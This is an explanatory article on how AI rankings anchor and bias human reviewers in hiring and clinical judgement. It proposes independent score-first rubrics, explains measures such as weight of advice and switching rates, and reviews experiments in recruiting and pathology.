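# Independent Scoring and Structured Rubrics in Human Reviews That Use AI Rankings

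## How an AI ranking shapes a human review

An AI ranking is an ordering, a score or a shortlist of candidates that a model produces and a human reviewer then sees. Employers use such rankings to sort job applications, and physicians and judges use similar scores. The human usually makes the final decision. Psychologists have studied how a machine's output changes that decision as anchoring and as automation bias. Research on anchoring began in the 1970s with guesses about numbers, and research on automation bias began with pilots in automated cockpits. One proposed remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own score before they see the model's.

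Suppose a recruiter has ten interview slots and 200 applications that a model has already ranked. Reading them all would take ten hours at three minutes each, so the recruiter starts at the top, reads carefully for a while, begins to skim, and stops at around number forty. Nine of the ten invitations go to people in the model's first fifteen. Nobody can tell from the ten names whether the recruiter agreed with the model or followed it.

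Many employers are in this position. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked employers how they automate recruitment. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, they tend to use the tools early, before any direct human contact, for tasks that include scoring and ranking CVs. One company received about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. The ICO also suspects that some employers describe a tool as decision support when in practice it makes the decision. It saw the conflict between speed and real human involvement most clearly in rejections. In the example above, the recruiter rejected 190 people, most of them without reading their applications.

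The form of the AI's output also matters. A sorted list shows the order of candidates but not the gaps between them, so numbers 10 and 11 may be practically tied. A numerical score shows those gaps. The hiring platform Eightfold, which Microsoft and PayPal use, rates each candidate's fit from zero to five, according to Kulp's *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* (2026). Letter grades are coarser. In a laboratory experiment by Langer, König and Busch, *Changing the means of managerial work* (2020), participants saw six applicants per round, two each with an A, a B and a C. A shortlist removes some candidates from the reviewer's view. The plaintiffs suing Eightfold allege that low-ranked candidates were removed before any human saw their applications, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026). Eightfold says the lawsuit has no merit. Zhao and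 Wei's *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes language models that reorder a shortlist and explain the evidence for each criterion. These explanations give the reviewer reasons for the ranking, which are probably harder to set aside than a number.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a value seen early to pull later judgements toward it, even when the value is uninformative. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

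A starting point that people produce themselves can also bias their estimates. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Some saw the sequence rising from 1, and others saw it falling from 8. Those who started from 8 gave higher estimates, presumably because they multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated from there. This will matter for the remedy, since a reviewer's own first score is also a starting point.

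The anchoring effect has held up. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions and stayed large after adjustment for publication bias. Random numbers had weaker effects or none. Maniadis's *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things, also found stronger anchoring with non-random anchors. An AI score is non-random, since it concerns the candidate under review, and it is on the scale the reviewer is about to use. An AI ranking may therefore influence reviewers more than the wheel of fortune influenced its subjects.

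Some obvious countermeasures to anchoring look weak. Schley and Weingarten link incentives to smaller effects, but Maniadis found no discernible difference. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, varied the conditions directly and found that incentives did little. A page break between the anchor and the estimate also made little or no difference, so moving the ranking to an earlier screen is unlikely to help much.

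Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. According to the older account, people start at the anchor and adjust away from it in steps until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a recruiter would consider anything from 60 to 75 a fair score for an application. If the model's score is 90, the recruiter moves down and stops at about 75. If the model's score for the same application is 40, the recruiter moves up and stops at about 60.

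This account implies that people in a hurry should stop closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four preregistered studies with 898 participants, and found no effect of time pressure. One study deserves less weight because its time limit mostly cut the task short instead of making people work faster. Participants estimated the lengths of 30 rivers, and some had about two minutes for the whole set. Most of the hurried group finished only 12 to 17 rivers in a median of 124 seconds, while nearly everyone in the other group finished all 30 in a median of 266 seconds, which is about the same pace per river. The other three studies limited the time for each item and also found no effect. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the adjustment model, but they still think some model of this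 family is the most promising option.

The rival account is selective accessibility. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed that comparing a thing with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, which are then the easiest to recall when the person makes an estimate. On this account, a recruiter who sees a score of 4.6 out of 5 in effect asks whether the applicant is that good and looks for signs of it, so they notice a promotion on the CV but overlook a two-year gap. If the same CV had scored 2.1, the gap would stand out.

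In *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 97 students in one experiment and 31 in another. When an anchor was present, students who priced products or counted objects moved their eyes more and spent less time on the relevant material. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign of selective search, but it could just as well mean that the students read less. In the second experiment, anchors further from the truth produced longer response times and wider pupils, as effortful adjustment would. The metastudy's results also fit adjustment, or plain noise in people's judgements, better than they fit selective accessibility, which Röseler and colleagues regard as falsified. The question is still open, but the case for changing the order of work does not depend on the answer, because on either account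 the anchor has to come before the judgement to affect it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output without checking it, which produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on output that is wrong. For example, a recruiter invites an applicant whom the model ranked fourth, even though the applicant lacks a licence that the job requires. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a recruiter never opens a strong applicant's file because the model could not interpret an unusual career and ranked the applicant 140th. With ranked lists, omission errors are harder to catch than commission errors because they leave no trace in the applications that somebody read.

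*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people's performance on identical events with and without an automated aid, and attributes at least the omission errors to the presence of the aid, not just to human inattention. In the same experiment, people with the aid did modestly better on all the events where the aid did not err.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture among specialists. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. Accuracy rose overall, but in about 7% of the aided assessments, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. Some of those experts may have switched for reasons unrelated to the AI, which the study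 couldn't rule out because no group repeated the task unaided. Still, the figure is within the 6% to 11% range that earlier medical studies reported.

Deference is adopting the AI's judgement in place of one's own, whether it is right or wrong. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Under-reliance gets less attention, but Langer and colleagues point to decades of research in which mechanical ways of combining information about candidates improved on intuition, while the people meant to use them remained sceptical. Some researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion.

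### Three explanations for the same movement

Suppose a recruiter would have given an application 60 points, the model's score is 80, and the recruiter's final score is 70. At least three things could have happened.

Suppose a recruiter would have given a candidate 60 without the model, but sees its score of 80 and gives a score in between. The recruiter may have anchored on the 80, reading the whole file and forming what felt like an independent view, but scoring higher because of the number on the screen. The recruiter may instead have deferred to the model to save effort, glancing at the file, assuming the model had assessed it properly, and taking off a few points as a formality. Or the recruiter may have used good advice sensibly, treating the model's score as a second opinion and choosing a score halfway between the two.

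It is reasonable for a recruiter to end up halfway between their own score and the model's. If two judges are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their scores halves the error variance, and no other weighting does better. If the model's error variance is a third of the recruiter's, the best weight on the model rises to three quarters. Rosbach and colleagues cite about one half as the rational weight for well-intentioned, independent advice and about 30% as the weight people actually give it, so by that standard people usually move too little.

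However, the argument for averaging depends on the errors being unrelated. A recruiter who saw the AI's 80 first never formed an independent 60 to average with it, so the recruiter's score partly repeats the AI's. In the same article on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman made the more general point that overlapping sources of evidence make people more confident but less accurate.

An experimenter can partly distinguish these explanations. If reviewers know that the scores are random and their judgments still move toward them, that is anchoring. If they leave files unopened, that suggests deference. If they follow the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong, they are probably using it with some discernment. The distinctions are not sharp, though. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as part of automation bias, and a recruiter who defers out of laziness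 to an excellent model may still choose better people than a diligent colleague does.

The distinction matters because each explanation calls for a different response. If recruiters defer to save effort, they need more time, fewer files or a stronger sense of responsibility. A flight simulation study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers suggests that responsibility is hard to instil by instruction. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' own attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Anchoring can affect even a recruiter who is already working hard, so it makes sense to change the order in which information arrives and the way people search it. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) reduced anchoring in two studies by having people consider the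 opposite, looking for reasons why the anchor might be wrong. If the recruiter is using good advice well, any measure that weakens the model's influence will make the choices worse.

### The remedy in outline

Under the proposal, the reviewer first records an independent score, made before seeing the AI's output or other reviewers' scores. The reviewer uses a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, each with a scale whose levels the organisation has described in advance. The reviewer sees the AI's score only after recording their own. A rule set beforehand determines what happens if the two scores disagree. It might send any application with a gap of two levels or more to a second reviewer who has seen neither score. This is the score-first order. In the usual arrangement, the ranking-first order, the AI's output is visible before or while the reviewer judges.

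For the recruiter with 200 applications, the proposal removes much of the ranking's appeal. Langer and colleagues note that showing the system's output afterwards saves no time and may take more, since people still read everything and then have another opinion to consider. If the recruiter scores only the model's top forty, those scores may be independent, but the model's ranking alone still rules out the other 160 applicants.

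Scoring first also risks making the recruiter rely too little on the AI. After writing down 60, the recruiter has a personal starting point and perhaps some pride in it, and people already tend to give advice too little weight. Studies therefore need to test whether scoring first reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance by as much.

Having recruiters score applications before they see the AI ranking could reduce over-reliance on the model but increase total mistakes. In a hypothetical example, the model is right about 80 of 100 applications and wrong about 20. A recruiter who sees the ranking first follows the model on 12 of the 20 and overrules it on 8 of the 80, making 20 mistakes. If the recruiter scores first, they follow the model on only 6 of the 20, but they overrule it on 20 of the 80 because they are attached to their initial scores, making 26 mistakes. An experiment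 that counted only over-reliance would show errors falling by half.

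## Measuring how far a ranking moves a reviewer

To compare the score-first and ranking-first orders, an experimenter has to know how far the AI moves reviewers, and how often it moves them from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Most researchers start from the judge-advisor method, which psychologists developed to study advice between people. A participant, called the judge, first makes an estimate alone. The judge then sees an estimate from an advisor, which may be a person or an algorithm, and gives a final estimate, which may be unchanged. The score-first order has the same three steps, so an employer that adopts it also collects the data needed to measure the AI's influence.

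### Weight of advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first score to AI score that the reviewer moves:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (AI score − first score)

If a recruiter gives an application 60, sees the model's score of 80 and settles on 70, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the recruiter stayed at 60 and 1 if the recruiter moved to 80.

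The calculation requires the reviewer's first score because a final score can be close to the model's either because the reviewer moved toward it or because the two scores were already close. Suppose two recruiters both finish at 78 when the model's score is 80. One started at 60 and moved 18 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.9, while the other started at 77 and moved one of three points, a weight of about 0.33. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) gives this ambiguity as a reason to measure weight of advice as well as closeness to the model.

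Psychologists often quote 0.3 as the typical weight people give to advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The results showed signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. On either figure, people give their own first estimate more weight than the advice, perhaps because they know the reasons behind their own estimate.

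The measure is undefined when the reviewer's first score equals the AI's, because the denominator is then zero. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British general practitioners to estimate the risk of colorectal cancer in 20 hypothetical patients, before and after seeing the output of a real risk calculator. They had to exclude 215 of the 3,140 responses (7%) because the first estimate already matched the calculator's. The average weight therefore describes only how people respond when they initially disagree with the AI.

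The weight is also hard to interpret when the model's score is close to the recruiter's first score. A recruiter who moves from 60 to 64 after seeing a model score of 80 has a weight of 0.2. If the model's score were 62, the same four-point change would give a weight of 2, although the recruiter may only have noticed something new on a second reading. Weights can also be negative. A recruiter who drops from 60 to 55 after seeing the 80 has a weight of −0.25.

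Researchers usually set negative weight-of-advice values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Bailey and colleagues point out that this treats people who react against advice as if they had ignored it, which biases the average upward. The adjustment made little difference among the general practitioners, who moved away from the calculator's estimate in only nine responses. The treatment of the data may matter more in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), where people revised forecasts after seeing a recommendation. The pooled weight on a personal AI's recommendation was 0.55, while the weight-of-advice formula gave 0.41 after the researchers dropped gaps of less than five units and cut the ratios off at 0 and 1. The pooled estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.70, so the two figures are compatible, but a reader who saw only one of them could judge the recommendation's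 influence differently.

An average can also hide what people did. The general practitioners' mean weight was 0.54, but only 12% of the weights were between 0.4 and 0.6. They kept their first estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's in 27%. An employer who finds an average of 0.5 could have recruiters who average their own score with the model's, or recruiters who copy the model half the time and ignore it the other half. Only the first group gets the reduction in error that averaging brings, so the whole distribution is worth examining.

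Comparing workflows is also complicated because the weight may depend on the size of the disagreement. Earlier studies described in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found that people gave less weight to advice further from their own estimate. The general practitioners showed only a mild version of this effect. They moved more points when the calculator's estimate was further away, though at a slowly declining rate. On average, they started 16.5 percentage points from the calculator's estimate and moved 10.2 points toward it, or 62% of the distance. Averaging the individual weights gives 54%. The first calculation gives large disagreements more influence, while the second counts all disagreements equally, regardless of size.

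Regression avoids some of these problems. The formula can be rearranged as

final score = (1 − w) × first score + w × AI score

where w is the weight of advice. Instead of calculating w for each application, the researcher estimates it from all of them together. Nothing is divided by the gap, so cases of agreement can stay in and tiny gaps no longer produce enormous values. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose a version of this approach for studies of advice and suggest that it could serve research on anchoring as well. Regression has its own weakness, though. If the reviewer and the model mostly give the same applications high scores, it is hard to tell which of the two the final score followed.

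### When there is no first score

Reviewers who see the ranking first give no initial score to put into the formula, which limits much of the existing evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty asked for a decision before showing the advice, and only four included a version with the advice visible from the start. Most of the findings therefore concern people who had already committed to an answer, unlike a recruiter opening a ranked list.

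The anchoring index offers a way around the missing score. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), introduced it for experiments in which people judge whether a quantity is above or below a given number and then estimate it. Applied to hiring, it requires an experimenter to show the same applications to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, with a high AI score for one group and a low score for the other:

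anchoring index = (mean final score under the high AI score − mean final score under the low AI score) / (high AI score − low AI score)

If reviewers who see an 80 give an application 66 on average, and reviewers who see a 40 give it 54, the index is 12/40, or 0.30. The original version used medians, which are less sensitive than averages to a few wild guesses.

The index is closely related to the weight of advice. Suppose each reviewer has a private opinion of the application and reports (1 − w) times that opinion plus w times the AI score. Random assignment makes the private opinions equal on average in the two groups, so they cancel when the experimenter subtracts one mean from the other. This leaves w × (80 − 40), and dividing by 40 gives w. An index of 0.30 therefore corresponds to a weight of 0.30, but only if reviewers combine the two numbers this way.

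Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean index of 0.49. *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment on predictions, found 0.61, possibly because the anchors usually gave information about past values of the quantity and were in the same unit as the answer. An AI score is also relevant to the question and in the same unit.

To show whether the high score or the low score moved reviewers more, the experimenter needs a third group that sees no AI score. If this group's mean is 58 in the example, the 80 raised reviewers' mean score by 8 of a possible 22 points, or 36%, while the 40 lowered it by 4 of a possible 18, or 22%. Jacowitz and Kahneman also used such a group to choose their anchors, setting them at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the group's estimates. This keeps the displayed numbers within the range that people might have come up with themselves.

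With a sorted list, the experimenter can vary an application's position instead of its score. If reviewers give the application 66 in fifth place and 54 in thirty-fifth, each step down the list lowers their score by 0.4 points on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the anchoring index because the two have different units.

The method's main drawback is that at least one of the displayed scores has to be false, so it is suitable for a test on old applications but hard to justify on live ones. An employer cannot get the same answer from ordinary records by comparing applications that the model scored at 80 with others that it scored at 40, because the first group may be better. The index describes a group of reviewers and would be a poor basis for deciding which recruiter needs retraining, because psychologists have had little success in reliably measuring how susceptible one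 individual is to anchoring.

### Helpful and harmful switching

Neither formula includes the score the application deserved. The recruiter who moved from 60 to 70 has a weight of advice of 0.5 whatever that score was. If the application deserved 78, the move cut the error from 18 points to 8. If it deserved 62, the move raised the error from 2 points to 8.

The same problem affects two common measures for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invite an applicant. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction, as defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis object that neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

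To measure harm, the researcher has to sort the cases by who was right at the start. Two rates then matter:

- The harmful switching rate covers cases where the first judgement was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these that end up wrong.
- The helpful switching rate covers cases where the first judgement was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these that end up right.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the equivalent formulas, taken from Schemmer and colleagues. In that literature, the helpful rate is called relative AI reliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that people keep after receiving wrong advice, so it equals one minus the harmful rate.

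Suppose a recruiter is right and the model wrong on 10 applications, and the recruiter switches to the model's decision on 4 of them. On another 20, the recruiter is wrong and the model right, and the recruiter switches on 10. The harmful rate is 40%, the helpful rate is 50%, and the recruiter makes 6 more correct decisions overall. With a worse model, the numbers might be reversed, with 20 opportunities for harm and 10 for help. At the same two rates, the recruiter would then lose 8 correct decisions and gain only 5. Researchers should therefore report the counts along with the rates.

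*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) measured both rates in a judge-advisor experiment. Some participants received advice from a single AI on 50 cases. Depending on their group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. The AI was right 70% of the time, and participants' first answers across the whole experiment were right 64% of the time. The table gives the average rates. The harmful rate is one minus the paper's self-reliance figure.

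| Task | Switched to the AI when it was right | Switched to the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 59% | 51% |
| Reoffending | 36% | 27% |
| Dating | 42% | 44% |

People followed the AI much more often on income than on reoffending. But they were almost as willing to follow it when it was wrong as when it was right, and in the dating task they were slightly more willing when it was wrong. Participants varied a great deal, so small differences between the columns mean little. From the switch fractions alone (54%, 33% and 43%), a reader could tell that the AI had more influence in the income task, but not how poorly people told good advice from bad.

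Both rates leave out cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred from these cases. A recruiter who has already decided to reject a strong applicant may feel reassured on seeing that the model ranked the applicant 140th, and not look again. The AI may have contributed to that mistake, or the recruiter might have made it anyway. Raees and Papangelis show that researchers classify such a case differently. An older approach counts it as over-reliance, while the approach behind the two switching rates excludes it. A published rate of over-reliance can therefore depend on which convention a study uses.

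All these measures also require someone to know the right answer. In the income task, it was in the census data. An employer learns how well someone does the job only if it hires them, so a hiring test will probably have to use a substitute, such as the combined judgement of several experts who have not seen the AI's scores.

### The pathology experiment

The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues measured both how far the AI moved specialists' estimates and the harm it did, using a task from their own work. The participants estimated tumour cell percentages in 20 images with and without the AI, judging half of the images in each session against a ten-second countdown. The experiment also dealt with the missing first score differently, by collecting it two weeks earlier. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. The AI was a working cell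 detector that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the specialists saw realistic mistakes.

An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells required for a type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, a specialist switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgement, which gives the figure of about 7% (38 of 560).

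The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments. The harmful switching rate leaves out the many assessments in which the AI was right or the specialist was wrong to begin with, so it must be higher. If 120 assessments remained, for example, it would be 32%. The 7% is therefore not directly comparable with the rates in the table above.

By this count the AI led to nine more harmful switches than helpful ones, yet the average error fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. Both can happen because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still end up on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. If the true figure is 30%, a specialist who moves from 45% to 24% reduces the error from 15 points to 6 but falls below the threshold. The same would apply to a hiring score with a cut-off for interviews.

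Rosbach and colleagues used regression to measure how far the AI moved specialists' estimates. In the final estimate, the specialist's own baseline had a weight of 0.55 and the AI had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, with 19 in each condition. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to establish that time pressure made the errors larger.

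They also calculated a bounded version of the weight of advice, which averaged 0.51. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's score, so it always falls between 0 and 1. But it ignores direction, so with a first score of 60 and an AI score of 80, moving up to 65 and moving down to 50 both give 0.25. On this measure, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience.

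The weights also probably overstate the AI's influence somewhat, because no group repeated the task unaided. Suppose a specialist carelessly estimates 40% when the true figure and the AI's estimate are both 20%. Two weeks later the same specialist might say 25% even without help, and the regression would attribute the change to the AI. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the specialist's baseline, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of that difference may reflect specialists' ability to tell good estimates from bad ones, but the first group of cases includes many poor baselines that a second look would have improved anyway. The 0.30 is harder to explain this way, and suggests that specialists still moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own.

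Rosbach and colleagues note that their result for pathology specialists, 0.44, is above the typical weight of about 0.3 and similar to the 0.45 that Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 for advice from algorithms. The general practitioners' weight was higher, at 0.54, but the procedures differed. The general practitioners saw the calculator's estimate immediately after giving their own, with their first answer still in front of them, and had to retype that answer to keep it. The pathology specialists gave their second answer two weeks after their first, by which time they could have forgotten it. The general practitioners' weight was high even with the reminder, perhaps because they trusted the calculator. Half of them had read that it distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time, but this made no clear difference to how far they moved, so their trust may have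 come from something else.

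## How far recruiters follow AI recommendations, and whether warnings help

Hiring experiments differ widely in how far people followed an AI. In one, reviewers' choices matched the AI's preferences almost exactly. In another, professionals mostly didn't follow the AI, even though they would have earned more by doing so. Reviewers had different amounts of other information, which probably explains much of the gap. In all of these experiments, people could see the AI's output while they judged the candidates, so the results also indicate what warnings, training and explanations can achieve if an employer keeps showing reviewers the ranking first.

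### Choosing between equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The participants came from an online survey platform and were not professional recruiters. In each round, they read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, indicated race. The fifth résumé was for a different job. Wilson and colleagues generated the work histories with ChatGPT and used ratings from 40 other people to give the first four candidates histories of similar quality.

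All participants did the first round without AI. The other three rounds came in random order, and in each one a simulated AI marked every candidate with a green tick or a red cross. A neutral AI recommended one candidate from each racial group. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased AI favoured one group at a realistic rate. Wilson and colleagues found this rate by having three language models rank 16,384 versions of the résumés. The models favoured White candidates for both high-paid and low-paid jobs. Some participants saw this bias and others saw the reverse.

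The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates, and how often participants gave White candidates two of the three interview places.

| Simulated AI | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
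| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, choices were close to even. The rate for low-paid jobs was 41%, which did not differ significantly from the 54% with a neutral AI. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rate. They departed from it only when the bias was severe, and then only slightly.

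The 90% is the share of rounds in which White candidates got two of the three places under the severely biased AI. Participants had to choose three people, and only four were qualified, so in effect they were deciding which qualified candidate to leave out. Wilson and colleagues discarded the 15% of rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, and some rounds with faulty recommendations, which left 1,526. In each of these, one group got two places and the other got one, so White candidates' share of all the places rose only from about 50% to 63%.

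The candidates' equal quality also limits what the experiment can show about deference. A recruiter with one interview place left and two applicants who seem equally good can reasonably choose the one with a green tick. A participant who followed the AI every time would have invited candidates just as good as those invited by a participant who ignored it. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so nobody had to choose between following it and picking the better person. A harmful switching rate can't be calculated because no choice among the four qualified candidates was a mistake.

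The experiment shows that an AI's recommendations can decide close calls, and that a biased AI will tip them in the same direction each time. Each decision is defensible on its own, but an employer that makes hundreds of them will discriminate. Close calls are probably common near the cut-off of a long list. When one candidate is clearly better, a recruiter has a reason to overrule the AI, so 90% is more likely an upper limit than a typical figure.

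People who thought poorly of the AI were still influenced by it. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates, participants who called its recommendations poor were 45% less likely to favour those candidates for high-paid jobs. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed decisions by 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes and by 49% when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to notice. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI only after using it.

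### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave professionals stronger reasons to judge for themselves. They had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. The HR professionals chose whom to hire, and their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had done correctly. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and their pay depended on how much one of their borrowers had repaid.

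One group had no AI. A second had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had one that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The professionals in both AI groups saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very far. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

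The Joint Research Centre's two public accounts of the experiment both fit the data, though they seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", meaning that the AI had little influence on them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair, meaning that the two AIs had about the same influence.

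A small influence was still enough to change who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI. When they used the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and were less likely to choose Italians. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, in 1,000 such pairs. If an AI raises the men's chances from 50% to 55%, the recruiters choose 550 men and 450 women. Over a single recruiter's 12 decisions, the same increase adds an average of 0.6 men, which no manager would notice.

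The 2024 account adds that people ignored the AI in line with their own discriminatory preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals who said they preferred men or Germans tended to choose them. But these preferences had about the same effect with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI and no AI, so the fair AI did not suppress people's biases, and there was no sign that either AI strengthened them.

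Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed the AI much further. With high-paid jobs and a severely biased AI, they moved about 81% of the way from an even split to the AI's position. The professionals' move from 50% to 55% is 10% of the way, and some of that reflects the applicants' own merits. One likely reason is that the professionals could see how applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, and had a financial stake in those differences. They had also stated which characteristics mattered to them before seeing any recommendation, which may have made them more attached to their own criteria. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to say which of these mattered most.

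### When a better AI means less checking

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because the recruiter stops paying attention. The argument rests on a simple model. A candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives a score s between 0 and 1. A number a stands for the AI's precision. Good candidates' scores have the density a·s^(a−1), which puts most of them near 1 when a is high. Bad candidates' scores have the mirror-image density, a·(1−s)^(a−1). When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. If p is the share of candidates who are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

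P(good given s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can go with the more likely answer or study the file, which in the model always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, and studying the file subtracts C. Studying is therefore worthwhile only when the risk of a mistake without it is greater than C, which happens when the probability above lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1, so fewer files fall in that range.

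Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.2. With an AI that would be right 65% of the time on its own, the recruiter studies 90% of the files and makes mistakes on 1.4% of all candidates. If the AI improves to 75%, the recruiter studies only 60% of the files, and mistakes rise to 4% because the recruiter relies on the AI alone for many more candidates and it is not yet accurate enough to keep mistakes down. If it improves to 97%, the recruiter studies 6% of the files, but mistakes fall to 1.2% because the AI makes so few. The recruiter is behaving sensibly in all three cases, since studying files takes effort, but the employer may be worse off when the AI improves.

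Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 freelance recruiters, who charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so there was a right answer for every applicant. Recruiters had either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and they knew which they had. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback, and the results come from the other 32. Dell'Acqua also left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

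| AI's accuracy | Decisions that matched the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

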